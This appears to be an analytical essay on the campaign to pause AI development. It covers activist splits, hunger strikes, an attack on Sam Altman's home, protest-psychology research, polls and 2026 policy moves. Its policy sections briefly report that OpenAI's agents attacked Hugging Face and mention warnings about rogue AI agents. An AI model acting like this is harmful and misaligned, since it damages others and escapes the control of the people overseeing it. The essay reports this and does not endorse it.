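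Signing together probably made it easier for employees to speak, because more than a thousand names came out on one morning and nobody had to be first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help to establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. The number of signatures grew by 190 in less than a week. This fits Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join once enough others have, but the number would also have grown if people had simply learned about the letter from the news.

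Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI almost immediately promised to do the same. No company has made a similar first move towards an open-ended halt to frontier training, and Amodei, the executive who has argued most publicly for slowing down, says he doesn't want one.

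## Do confrontation and violence change how supporters are seen?

Staff who signed the July letter had their employers' approval to ask for a slower pace. Protesters have no such access to the companies, and since 2024 they have disagreed about whether to break the law to get the companies' attention.

### The split over lawbreaking

Holly Elmore and Sam Kirchner once organised together. On 12 February 2024 PauseAI US protested outside OpenAI with No AGI, the name Kirchner then campaigned under. But Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had also been involved in PauseAI, wanted illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had "kicked them out". The two men founded Stop AI in 2024.

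PauseAI US later described its rules in a statement that an EA Forum post reproduces alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged*. Volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers inspect protesters' signs and reject any that could suggest violence, for instance by showing blood. One volunteer is assigned to keep protesters from blocking the pavement.

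Stop AI also calls itself nonviolent, but its members were willing to face arrest. After police arrested some of them for blocking OpenAI's doors, they tried to use the prosecution to win attention. In November 2025, an investigator for their public defender walked on stage at a San Francisco event and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to appear at their trial. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), the group boasted that the trial would be the first time "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction from AI.

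A trial could have given Stop AI a chance to question the head of OpenAI under oath, which no legal march had won. But members said the subpoena became void because Kirchner missed a court date, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. In early December, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. In February 2026, he and another member were still awaiting trial over the earlier protests.

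### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter was no longer part of Stop AI when he began his hunger strike. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI later said that it had removed him. On 1 September he set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters and stopped eating. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives, use its resources to help end the global race through international negotiations, and have Dario Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He left a letter for Amodei with a security guard and said he would continue the strike until Amodei met him.

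Michaël Trazzi began a second strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi urged the company's managers and staff to do everything they could to stop the race. He also asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same, which became the main demand of the march he organised six months later. He stopped before mid-September, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to end the strike. Reichstadter ended his after 30 days. Neither company responded, though Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered the strikes.

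A reader of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a post on the EA Forum, thought Reichstadter was harming himself for almost nothing. They argued that a hunger strike can work by forcing someone to act or by attracting public attention. They thought this one plainly couldn't force Anthropic to act, and expected it to interest only people who already agreed. They also feared that attention would encourage others to go on hunger strike, and reported the post to the moderators.

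The press coverage suggests that the reader was too pessimistic about how much attention the strike would get, but the fear of imitation was more justified. Reichstadter had inspired Trazzi, who ended up needing medical advice, and a 71-year-old activist who visited Reichstadter said she might begin her own strike. By Michael Spence's reasoning, going without food for a month is strong evidence of sincerity, but nobody seems to have measured whether it made members of the public more favourable to a pause.

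Another reader had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that such protests work, but was very unsure whether the findings applied to hunger strikes, which involve few people and mainly harm the strikers. The reader also thought effective altruists were too quick to dismiss protest.

### What happened with Sam Kirchner

In the autumn of 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who thought frightening people too much made them shut down. The group began to talk about more than extinction. This apparently frustrated Kirchner, who walked out of a planning meeting in November. Hall says that Kirchner later returned, asked for access to the group's money, hit Hall when he refused and told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but Stop AI expelled him and told the police it was worried about what he might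 do.

On the morning of 21 November, members found his home unlocked and empty. That same morning, someone called emergency services about a man threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its staff to stay inside and sent them pictures of the man it suspected.

It is unclear how dangerous the situation was. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and kill people. Futurism ran the headline *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*. But Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that he owned a weapon, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that there was no sign of "active threat activity". Accounts of the argument over money also differ. City Journal wrote that Kirchner wanted the money to buy a weapon, while Stop AI's statement at the time said only that his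 behaviour had made Hall fear he might get one. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and no court had considered the allegations.

Stop AI warned the police and the companies about its own co-founder, Kirchner, and publicly disowned what he had done, which is presumably what its critics would want a group in its position to do. But it ended its statement with a message to him that included the words "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the EA Forum found this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear that Kirchner might hurt them. PauseAI US said that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, and openly acknowledged their joint protest in February 2024.

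### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody attacked Altman's home in San Francisco with an incendiary device, which set fire to an outside gate but injured nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to the city to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026)). They also cite writings in which he warned of "our impending extinction".

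California charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. The district attorney alleges that he tried to kill Altman and a security guard (OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026)). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. In May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had acted during a mental health crisis and had not wanted to hurt anyone. She had earlier called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026)).

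In June, police were investigating whether he had help. The known evidence was thin. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that an unidentified young woman had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers said they were not asking for it at that stage, and Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether there is enough evidence for a trial. At that point, no court had ruled on what he did or why.

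Both campaign groups deny that he was ever a member, but he had posted in their public online forums. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he joined its Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group says that none explicitly called for violence, though one from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI says that he joined its forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again. According to KRDO, he also talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

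The account of the 34 messages comes from PauseAI, which had an interest in showing that the connection was slight. But the server was public, so other people could have contradicted the account. Elmore added that the man who posted them took no further steps to join the organisation, and that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise.

### Who got the blame?

PauseAI condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Some people online nevertheless called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "incendiary rhetoric" used in discussions about AI. OpenAI was more restrained, saying there was no place for violence against anyone, whichever lab they worked at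 or side they were on.

Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she faced questions about the suspect, and she told Goldman that she felt "smeared" by the connection. This immediately hindered lawful campaigners, since she had to spend part of an important week talking about somebody else's alleged crime.

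Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the critical newsletter AI Panic, made the most direct accusation. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that when prominent people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if an anxious young follower does something extreme. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made a similar argument about Kirchner's case.

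Supporters of the campaigns reply that lawful protest makes violence less likely. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology. He said the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

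### Do warnings of extinction lead to violence?

There is some evidence that the warnings mattered to both men. In a press release for 21 November, the day he disappeared, Kirchner described letting OpenAI build superintelligence as "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved. Other activists said he was consumed by the idea that AI might harm his sister. People in the movement also worried about the effect of such language. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, responded to the disappearance by asking others to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

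A warning can frighten someone without being the reason for what they do next. Tens of thousands of people have signed statements about the danger of superintelligence, and many more have read about it. Two people have come to public attention for alleged threats or violence, and one of them was psychotic, according to his lawyer. We can't tell from two cases whether he would have fixated on another fear if he had never heard of AI risk.

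Kirchner's case also fits the accusation less well than it first appears to, because he fell out with Stop AI while it was making its message less apocalyptic. Softer language may well protect newcomers from despair, but it seems to have annoyed Kirchner, who most needed calming.

There is equally little evidence for the outlet theory. Kirchner had organised protests, joined blockades and helped lead a group for well over a year, so he had more outlets for his fear than almost anyone. On the other hand, because he belonged to a group, other members saw him change and alerted the police. Moreno-Gama seems to have had no such circle, at least among activists. Stop AI's rule against discussing violence kept such talk off its forum, but after he fell silent, nobody there could talk him out of anything. If the theory is right, some people who were tempted by violence went to a march instead, but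 nobody knows how many.

Violence of this kind is so rare that even a large effect from stark warnings would be hard to detect. If the warnings doubled the number of attackers from one to two in every ten million listeners, no survey could find the increase, though the extra attack would matter enormously to its victim. Researchers could more easily test whether reading that extinction is near makes people more willing to excuse violence, and whether inviting them to lobby or march reverses the effect. No such experiment on AI appears to exist.

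The accusation that it is incendiary to say AI could kill everyone also applies to many people who aren't campaigners. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. If the danger is real, people need to hear about it even if a few of them react badly. Campaigners can still choose what they add to the warning. Someone who believes that a catastrophe is close has more reason to consider violence if they also believe that every lawful way of stopping it has failed. Campaigners can make the case for a pause without giving an exact date or claiming that protest is hopeless.

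### How the public reacts to radical protest

A more common problem is that people can dislike activists even when they agree with them. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, Bashir and colleagues (2013) first asked 228 Americans to describe typical feminists and typical environmentalists. The answers were overwhelmingly negative and included words such as "man-hating" and "tree-hugger". In a later experiment, 140 Americans read an article urging them to live more sustainably. The writer was a stereotypical environmentalist who held rallies outside chemical laboratories in one version, an activist who organised social events to raise money in another, and an unspecified person in the third. Readers were less inclined to follow the advice when it came from the stereotypical activist than from either of the other writers.

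The stereotypical activist in that experiment had broken no law, so an ordinary PauseAI march could put some people off even if every sign is inspected. The pause symbol may have a similar effect. A researcher who argues for caution without ⏸️ beside her name is closer to the experiment's unidentified writer, but if she adds the symbol, readers can see from it that she belongs to a campaign. However, an emoji is a much weaker cue than a rally, and the readers in the experiment were deciding about their own habits, such as how much to recycle. They might react differently if asked to support a treaty.

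More extreme behaviour reduces support more clearly. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less after reading about extreme protests. In five, they also became less favourable to the cause itself, largely regardless of their earlier views. Participants found the extreme actions immoral, so they felt less connection with the protesters and identified with them less. The researchers called this a dilemma because the same actions can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

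Based on this evidence, blocking OpenAI's doors probably made Stop AI less popular. PauseAI's leaders fear that it hurt PauseAI's popularity too, but a movement's radicals can also increase support for its moderates, which is called a positive radical flank effect.

In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group that was either also moderate or more radical. The moderate group gained support when the second group used radical tactics, including property destruction or violence, because it seemed less radical by comparison.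 Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

Stop AI differs from PauseAI in both its demands and its tactics, since it wants a permanent ban and breaks the law. These results suggest that its blockades would help PauseAI look reasonable, while its demand for a permanent ban would make little difference.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect after a real protest. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent several days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 1,400 people before and after. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established, moderate climate group. Across the whole sample, support for Friends of the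 Earth rose from about 50% to 53%.

The study had no comparison group because everyone in Britain could hear about the blockade. A United Nations climate summit began at almost the same time, and people who followed news of the summit may have both noticed the blockade and warmed to Friends of the Earth without one causing the other. The study is therefore weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, but it shows that a hated protest need not reduce support for a more moderate group.

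These findings are compatible because the same blockade can hurt the group that carries it out, help a moderate group in the same movement, and reduce sympathy for the cause they share. Whether the movement gains overall depends on which of these effects is largest, and none of the studies settles that for AI.

### Can PauseAI expect the same benefit?

The comparison that helped moderates only works if people see two separate groups. Participants in the experiments read a clear description of each, and British adults had known Friends of the Earth for decades. PauseAI and Stop AI are young organisations with similar names, and both protest outside OpenAI. Even regular readers of the EA Forum have blamed one for what the other did. Goldman's article carefully explains how they differ, but its headline introduces them together as "the anti-AI groups facing questions". Elmore expects people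 to learn to tell the groups apart as AI becomes a bigger political issue. If she is right, PauseAI may later benefit from Stop AI's blockades, even though they hurt it now.

The attack on Altman's home is also unlike anything in the motorway study. Just Stop Oil, an organisation, openly carried out a planned, nonviolent disruption, whereas the police arrested one young man whom both AI groups disown. Simpson and colleagues included violence among the radical tactics they tested, but their participants read about an imaginary faction and had no reason to fear for a real victim. It would be reckless to infer that the attack helped PauseAI, and the research offers no evidence that a movement would gain overall from violence.

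People's existing opinions also matter. Most Americans and Britons already had views about climate change or animal experiments when psychologists surveyed them, but many have never thought about a halt to AI training. Weakly held opinions should be easier to change, so both the harm to the cause and the benefit to moderates could be larger for AI. The target of the protest may matter too. A blocked motorway annoys thousands of ordinary drivers, whereas a blocked office door mostly inconveniences the staff of a wealthy company, which the public may mind less. The employees who hid indoors in November 2025 presumably minded more, and they are among the people campaigners most want to persuade.

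The attack didn't visibly frighten supporters away. The San Francisco march of July 2026 was at least as large as the one in March, and more than a thousand company employees signed their own letter later that month. But people who already agree are the least likely to be put off, and crowd sizes don't show how many others considered joining and decided against it.

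## Is there a public behind the campaigns, and have they changed policy?

Marches attract people who already care about AI, so crowd size is a poor measure of wider public opinion. Polls reach a much wider group, and since 2023 they have found that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In August 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed that ordinary people were much more cautious than elites.

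Pollsters with no obvious stake in the answer have found much the same. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was moving too fast and 2% thought it was too slow. The share who thought it was too fast was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026)) and 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). However, people who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want anybody to stop developing it.

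### Pause, ban or slow down?

Questions about an actual halt get much less consistent answers. In the week after the 2023 letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. The think tank Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support.

Later questions differed even more, and some of the organisations that asked them had an interest in the answer. Verasight, a commercial survey firm, ran the poll in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), promotes attention to AI risk. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill that two progressive members of Congress had just announced, and Common Dreams published the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The Blaze's *Most think AI could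 do this to humanity* (2026) reports the American figures from a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. The last poll in the table is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Pollster and American sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Verasight, 1,509 adults | For or against a temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% for, 16% against |
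| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| June 2026 | The same survey | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | For or against a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
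| September 2026 | Public First for Politico, 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. Voters easily preferred a ban to no regulation when the ban was explicitly temporary and would last until research proved stronger systems safe, which is very close to what Holly Elmore asks for. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only about a fifth chose a ban. The institute concluded that support for the ban mostly reflected opposition to leaving AI unregulated. A supporter of a pause could object that the standards sounded better than any that exist, because they included guardrails to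 stop AI from escaping human control. If nobody yet knows how to build those guardrails, voters were choosing an option that isn't available.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This proposal is much like the Statement on Superintelligence, and it got four times as much support as a ban did when people had to choose between a ban and standards. One reason is probably that it would forbid a future technology and leave companies free to improve today's models. Another is that the question asked people only whether they agreed, and respondents tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they don't have to give anything up.

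Future of Life Institute (2025) published a poll with a similar problem. Nearly three-quarters of American adults supported developing AI slowly under heavy regulation, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both, even though companies can't develop AI slowly and pause development at the same time. Many of them may have just wanted more caution.

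A middle option in a poll attracts people who would otherwise accept a pause. Quinnipiac let people choose to slow down, and more chose that than chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference that month. Verasight offered no middle option and introduced the pause as something "some experts" had proposed, which may have made it sound more respectable. Data for Progress asked about a pause and a ban on superintelligence in one question, so we can't tell how many people wanted the pause and how many mainly wanted the ban.

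If these polls are roughly right, between a fifth and a third of Americans prefer a halt when they can choose something milder, and about half to two-thirds will accept a halt when they have no milder option. Campaigners who cite the larger numbers are quoting real results, but many of the people counted in them would be satisfied with much less than a pause.

Politico's question got similar answers abroad. Public First interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%, according to the Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* (Digi24). The Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) says that between 31% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue.

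### What happens when a question mentions China

Americans' support for slowing AI development seems to weaken when a poll asks whether they would accept falling behind other countries. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move fast "to stay ahead of countries like China". In September 2026, Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that people were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

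The wording probably explains the difference. Fox mentioned China only as a reason to hurry, so people could choose caution without accepting that the US might lose its lead, while Politico asked them to accept that possibility. Nearly half of Donald Trump's voters said the US must not fall behind even if staying ahead was risky. In several of the six countries, majorities were willing to let their own country fall behind, but this is easier to say in Europe, which has hardly any frontier developers to hold back.

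Americans are also unsure who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the US was, and 43% considered it extremely or very important for the US to lead. Someone who believes China is already ahead could see an American pause as surrender, but might welcome a joint pause that stopped China from getting further ahead. PauseAI wants a joint pause, so a question about the US stopping alone does not measure support for its proposal.

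### Why do so few supporters march?

Britain has about 55 million adults. If 51% of them favour a pause, that is about 28 million people, yet the London march of November 2026 drew hundreds. If 500 people came and all of them wanted a pause, about one supporter in 56,000 attended.

One reason is that answering a pollster takes no effort or prior thought. PauseAI US says that most Americans have never heard that frontier AI can be paused. If so, many respondents first considered the idea when the pollster asked about it. They may have answered sincerely and forgotten about it soon after.

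Agreement is also different from salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone relative to other issues. Polls on AI seldom measure salience well. Fox News has found that voters consider AI regulation urgent, but people can call several things urgent and vote on something else. Public Citizen (2026) lists a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI, but a real candidate also belongs to a party and has views on taxes and immigration. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey from shortly before the midterm elections in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence, but the survey shows little about how they chose a candidate. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, so its salience presumably had room to grow.

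Some people feel they can't make any difference, and it is hard to recommend a protest to someone who thinks the outcome is already settled. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving lorries, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll also expected companies to build superhuman AI anyway.

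Others assume that somebody else will deal with the problem. Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old PauseAI activist in Germany, assumed this when he first thought about superintelligence as a computer science student. He believed it was at least fifty years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that other people would take care of it if somebody did. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) reports that recent progress in AI changed his mind and that he gave up his doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. PauseAI's Berlin rally that September was one of the first of its kind in Germany, so most Germans who shared his worry had never had one nearby to attend.

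The majority's worries also differ from the campaigners'. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own, the danger PauseAI's speakers mostly talk about. In the Associated Press poll, protecting workers ranked about as high as keeping AI under human control. Someone afraid of losing their job may agree with a pause but find a union meeting more useful than a march about extinction.

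The polls disagree about which age group is most worried about AI, so they are little help to campaigners deciding whether to recruit younger or older people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The Associated Press found more concern about the speed of AI development among people under 30 than among those over 60. The two polls asked different questions, and the institute recruited its respondents through online panels that anyone can join, which could explain some of the disagreement.

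Data centres have made AI an issue in many local elections, partly because people can see a building site and a council can refuse permission for it. But opposition to them is conditional too. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would rather have no local data centre than one without AI rules, while only 38% would rather have none than one with safeguards.

### What the groups do with public opinion

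The member of the European Parliament who couldn't act without public support gave PauseAI the theory that sympathetic politicians will act if campaigners show that voters care.

The polls create a difficulty for this theory. In 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down, but politicians did not slow it down, so majority support in surveys was not enough. Politicians probably want to know how many people would change their vote, donate or complain, which polls don't measure very well. Protests and phone calls are better evidence of this, which gives campaign groups a reason to exist even when most people already agree with them.

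On its fundraising page, PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers, more than 5,000 calls and emails, and over fifty local groups in 25 states. These figures show how active the organisation has been, but not whether any lawmaker acted differently as a result. If every call and email had gone to one of the 535 voting members of Congress, each office would have received about nine, few enough to overlook easily. The meetings may have mattered more, since an hour with a constituent who knows the subject is harder to ignore than a form email. A study could compare the later votes and statements of lawmakers whom volunteers visited with those of similar lawmakers they didn't.

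The group's only claim of an effect is that 500 calls went towards "successfully preventing AI regulation preemption", meaning attempts in Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such measure from a budget bill. State attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, and only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The calls may have contributed a little, but the vote was too lopsided to have depended on them.

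### The 2023 letter and the Bletchley summit

A claim that a campaign influenced a government decision is more convincing when the decision resembles the campaign's demands and there is a record of officials responding to the campaign. Timing alone is weak evidence, because campaigners and governments often react to the same news.

The 2023 letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't stop. In June, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced an AI safety summit, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including the US and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but didn't agree to pause anything. Britain set up an institute to test advanced models, which comes closer to the letter's request for oversight than to its main demand.

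The letter may have helped bring the subject to Sunak's attention, but so did other events. ChatGPT had become very popular, and in May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When those executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction a few days later, he responded publicly, which links him more clearly to that statement than to the pause letter. The summit also commissioned a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both documents, so one prominent supporter of a pause gained influence over what governments read. But Bengio was among the most cited computer scientists in the world, and might well have been chosen without signing either.

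### The British politicians' letter on Google

The campaigns have a much better record with a smaller demand. In June 2025, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking a promise made at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety information about its models. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March but published its safety documentation only weeks later. In August, TIME reported that more than 60 British politicians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had signed an open letter making the same accusation.

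PauseAI UK released the letter, so we know the politicians got the complaint from the group, which persuaded them to sign. The campaign influenced what politicians were willing to say, but Google had to decide whether to change, and it told TIME that it was already fulfilling its commitments. The protest was part of the same campaign as the letter. The few dozen people outside an office may have impressed some politicians, or emails and meetings alone may have persuaded them.

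The demand was also much easier to support than a pause. The politicians only had to ask Google to keep its own promise, and nobody had to worry about China.

### A pause reaches Congress

In early September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. According to Common Dreams, they had not yet introduced it when the Data for Progress poll came out on 9 September. The bill combines the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence with a pause like the one in the 2023 letter, but this pause could end before researchers can prove that stronger systems are safe.

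Campaigners had promoted both ideas for years, so they very probably made the bill easier to imagine, but the resemblance doesn't show that Sanders or Casar got the ideas from them. The two legislators announced the bill before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning can't have prompted it, but after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly. Bannon had signed the Statement on Superintelligence the year before, so the campaign and the forum have at least one person in common. Also on 15 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen said that "we need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In 2023 a Vox writer had called slowing AI down practically taboo in the technology industry. The best evidence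 that the Overton window has moved is that a senator could now call for a slowdown without sounding strange. Three days before Van Hollen spoke, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had also said that AI should slow down, which made it safer for a politician to say so.

### Trump's refusal and the talks with China

Trump has more power than anyone else to pause American AI, but he has refused because he thinks a slowdown would give China an advantage. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and that hasn't changed his position. Few people thought either party was better on AI, so he may see little risk of losing votes to Democrats over it.

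On 29 September, four days after announcing talks with China on the subject, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord contains no pause. It is much closer to Amodei's proposal to admit outside evaluators than to anything the marchers had asked for, and the companies signed it, so they are a more likely source than the marchers. The accord also doesn't require companies to meet independent safety standards, a requirement that 86% of Americans support even if it slows development, according to a Quinnipiac poll published a day later.

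The talks with China look more like a campaign demand. In July, Stop the AI Race asked for an international agreement that included China. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments, according to Axios and Reuters. The dialogue could be a first step towards a treaty, since two countries that can't discuss accidents are unlikely to agree on inspections. But that same week Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". Governments also have reason to discuss AI accidents without any protests, and no public record connects the dialogue with the marchers.

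In Europe, political support for a pause has reportedly been linked to warnings from people inside the industry. According to Digi24, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause in her annual speech that September. She argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, politicians should be too. She invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the European Union could support the industry's own efforts, which sounds more like slowing development than halting it. The EU had also spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI, so it would be asking European companies to slow down before they had got very far.

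### What else could explain the change?

In September 2026, governments paid much more attention to the idea of an AI slowdown than they had in the spring. The protests don't explain this well, because PauseAI had made the same demand for more than three years, the crowds in 2026 were still in the hundreds, and the October walkout took place after the accord and the talks with China.

The incidents fit the timing better. Detailed reports of the July attack on Hugging Face came out in late August, just before Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slower pace. Quinnipiac introduced its poll by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and von der Leyen cited developers.

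The incidents do not seem to have changed public opinion much. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was 63% in February and 64% in October, though the two figures come from different pollsters. Quinnipiac also found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March. Most people were already worried. Politicians changed more than the public, probably because the danger had become a news event and executives had made it respectable to talk about.

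The campaigners may still have mattered. PauseAI had spent three years promoting a policy that politicians could take up, and the Sanders–Casar bill fits quite well with Will Petillo's argument about preparing for a warning. We would be more confident in this explanation if the sponsors or their staff said where they got the idea.

### Does asking for a pause help weaker rules?

PauseAI US expects most of its impact to come from making moderate safety measures easier to pass. A politician who wants mandatory testing can present it as a compromise if other people are asking for a complete halt.

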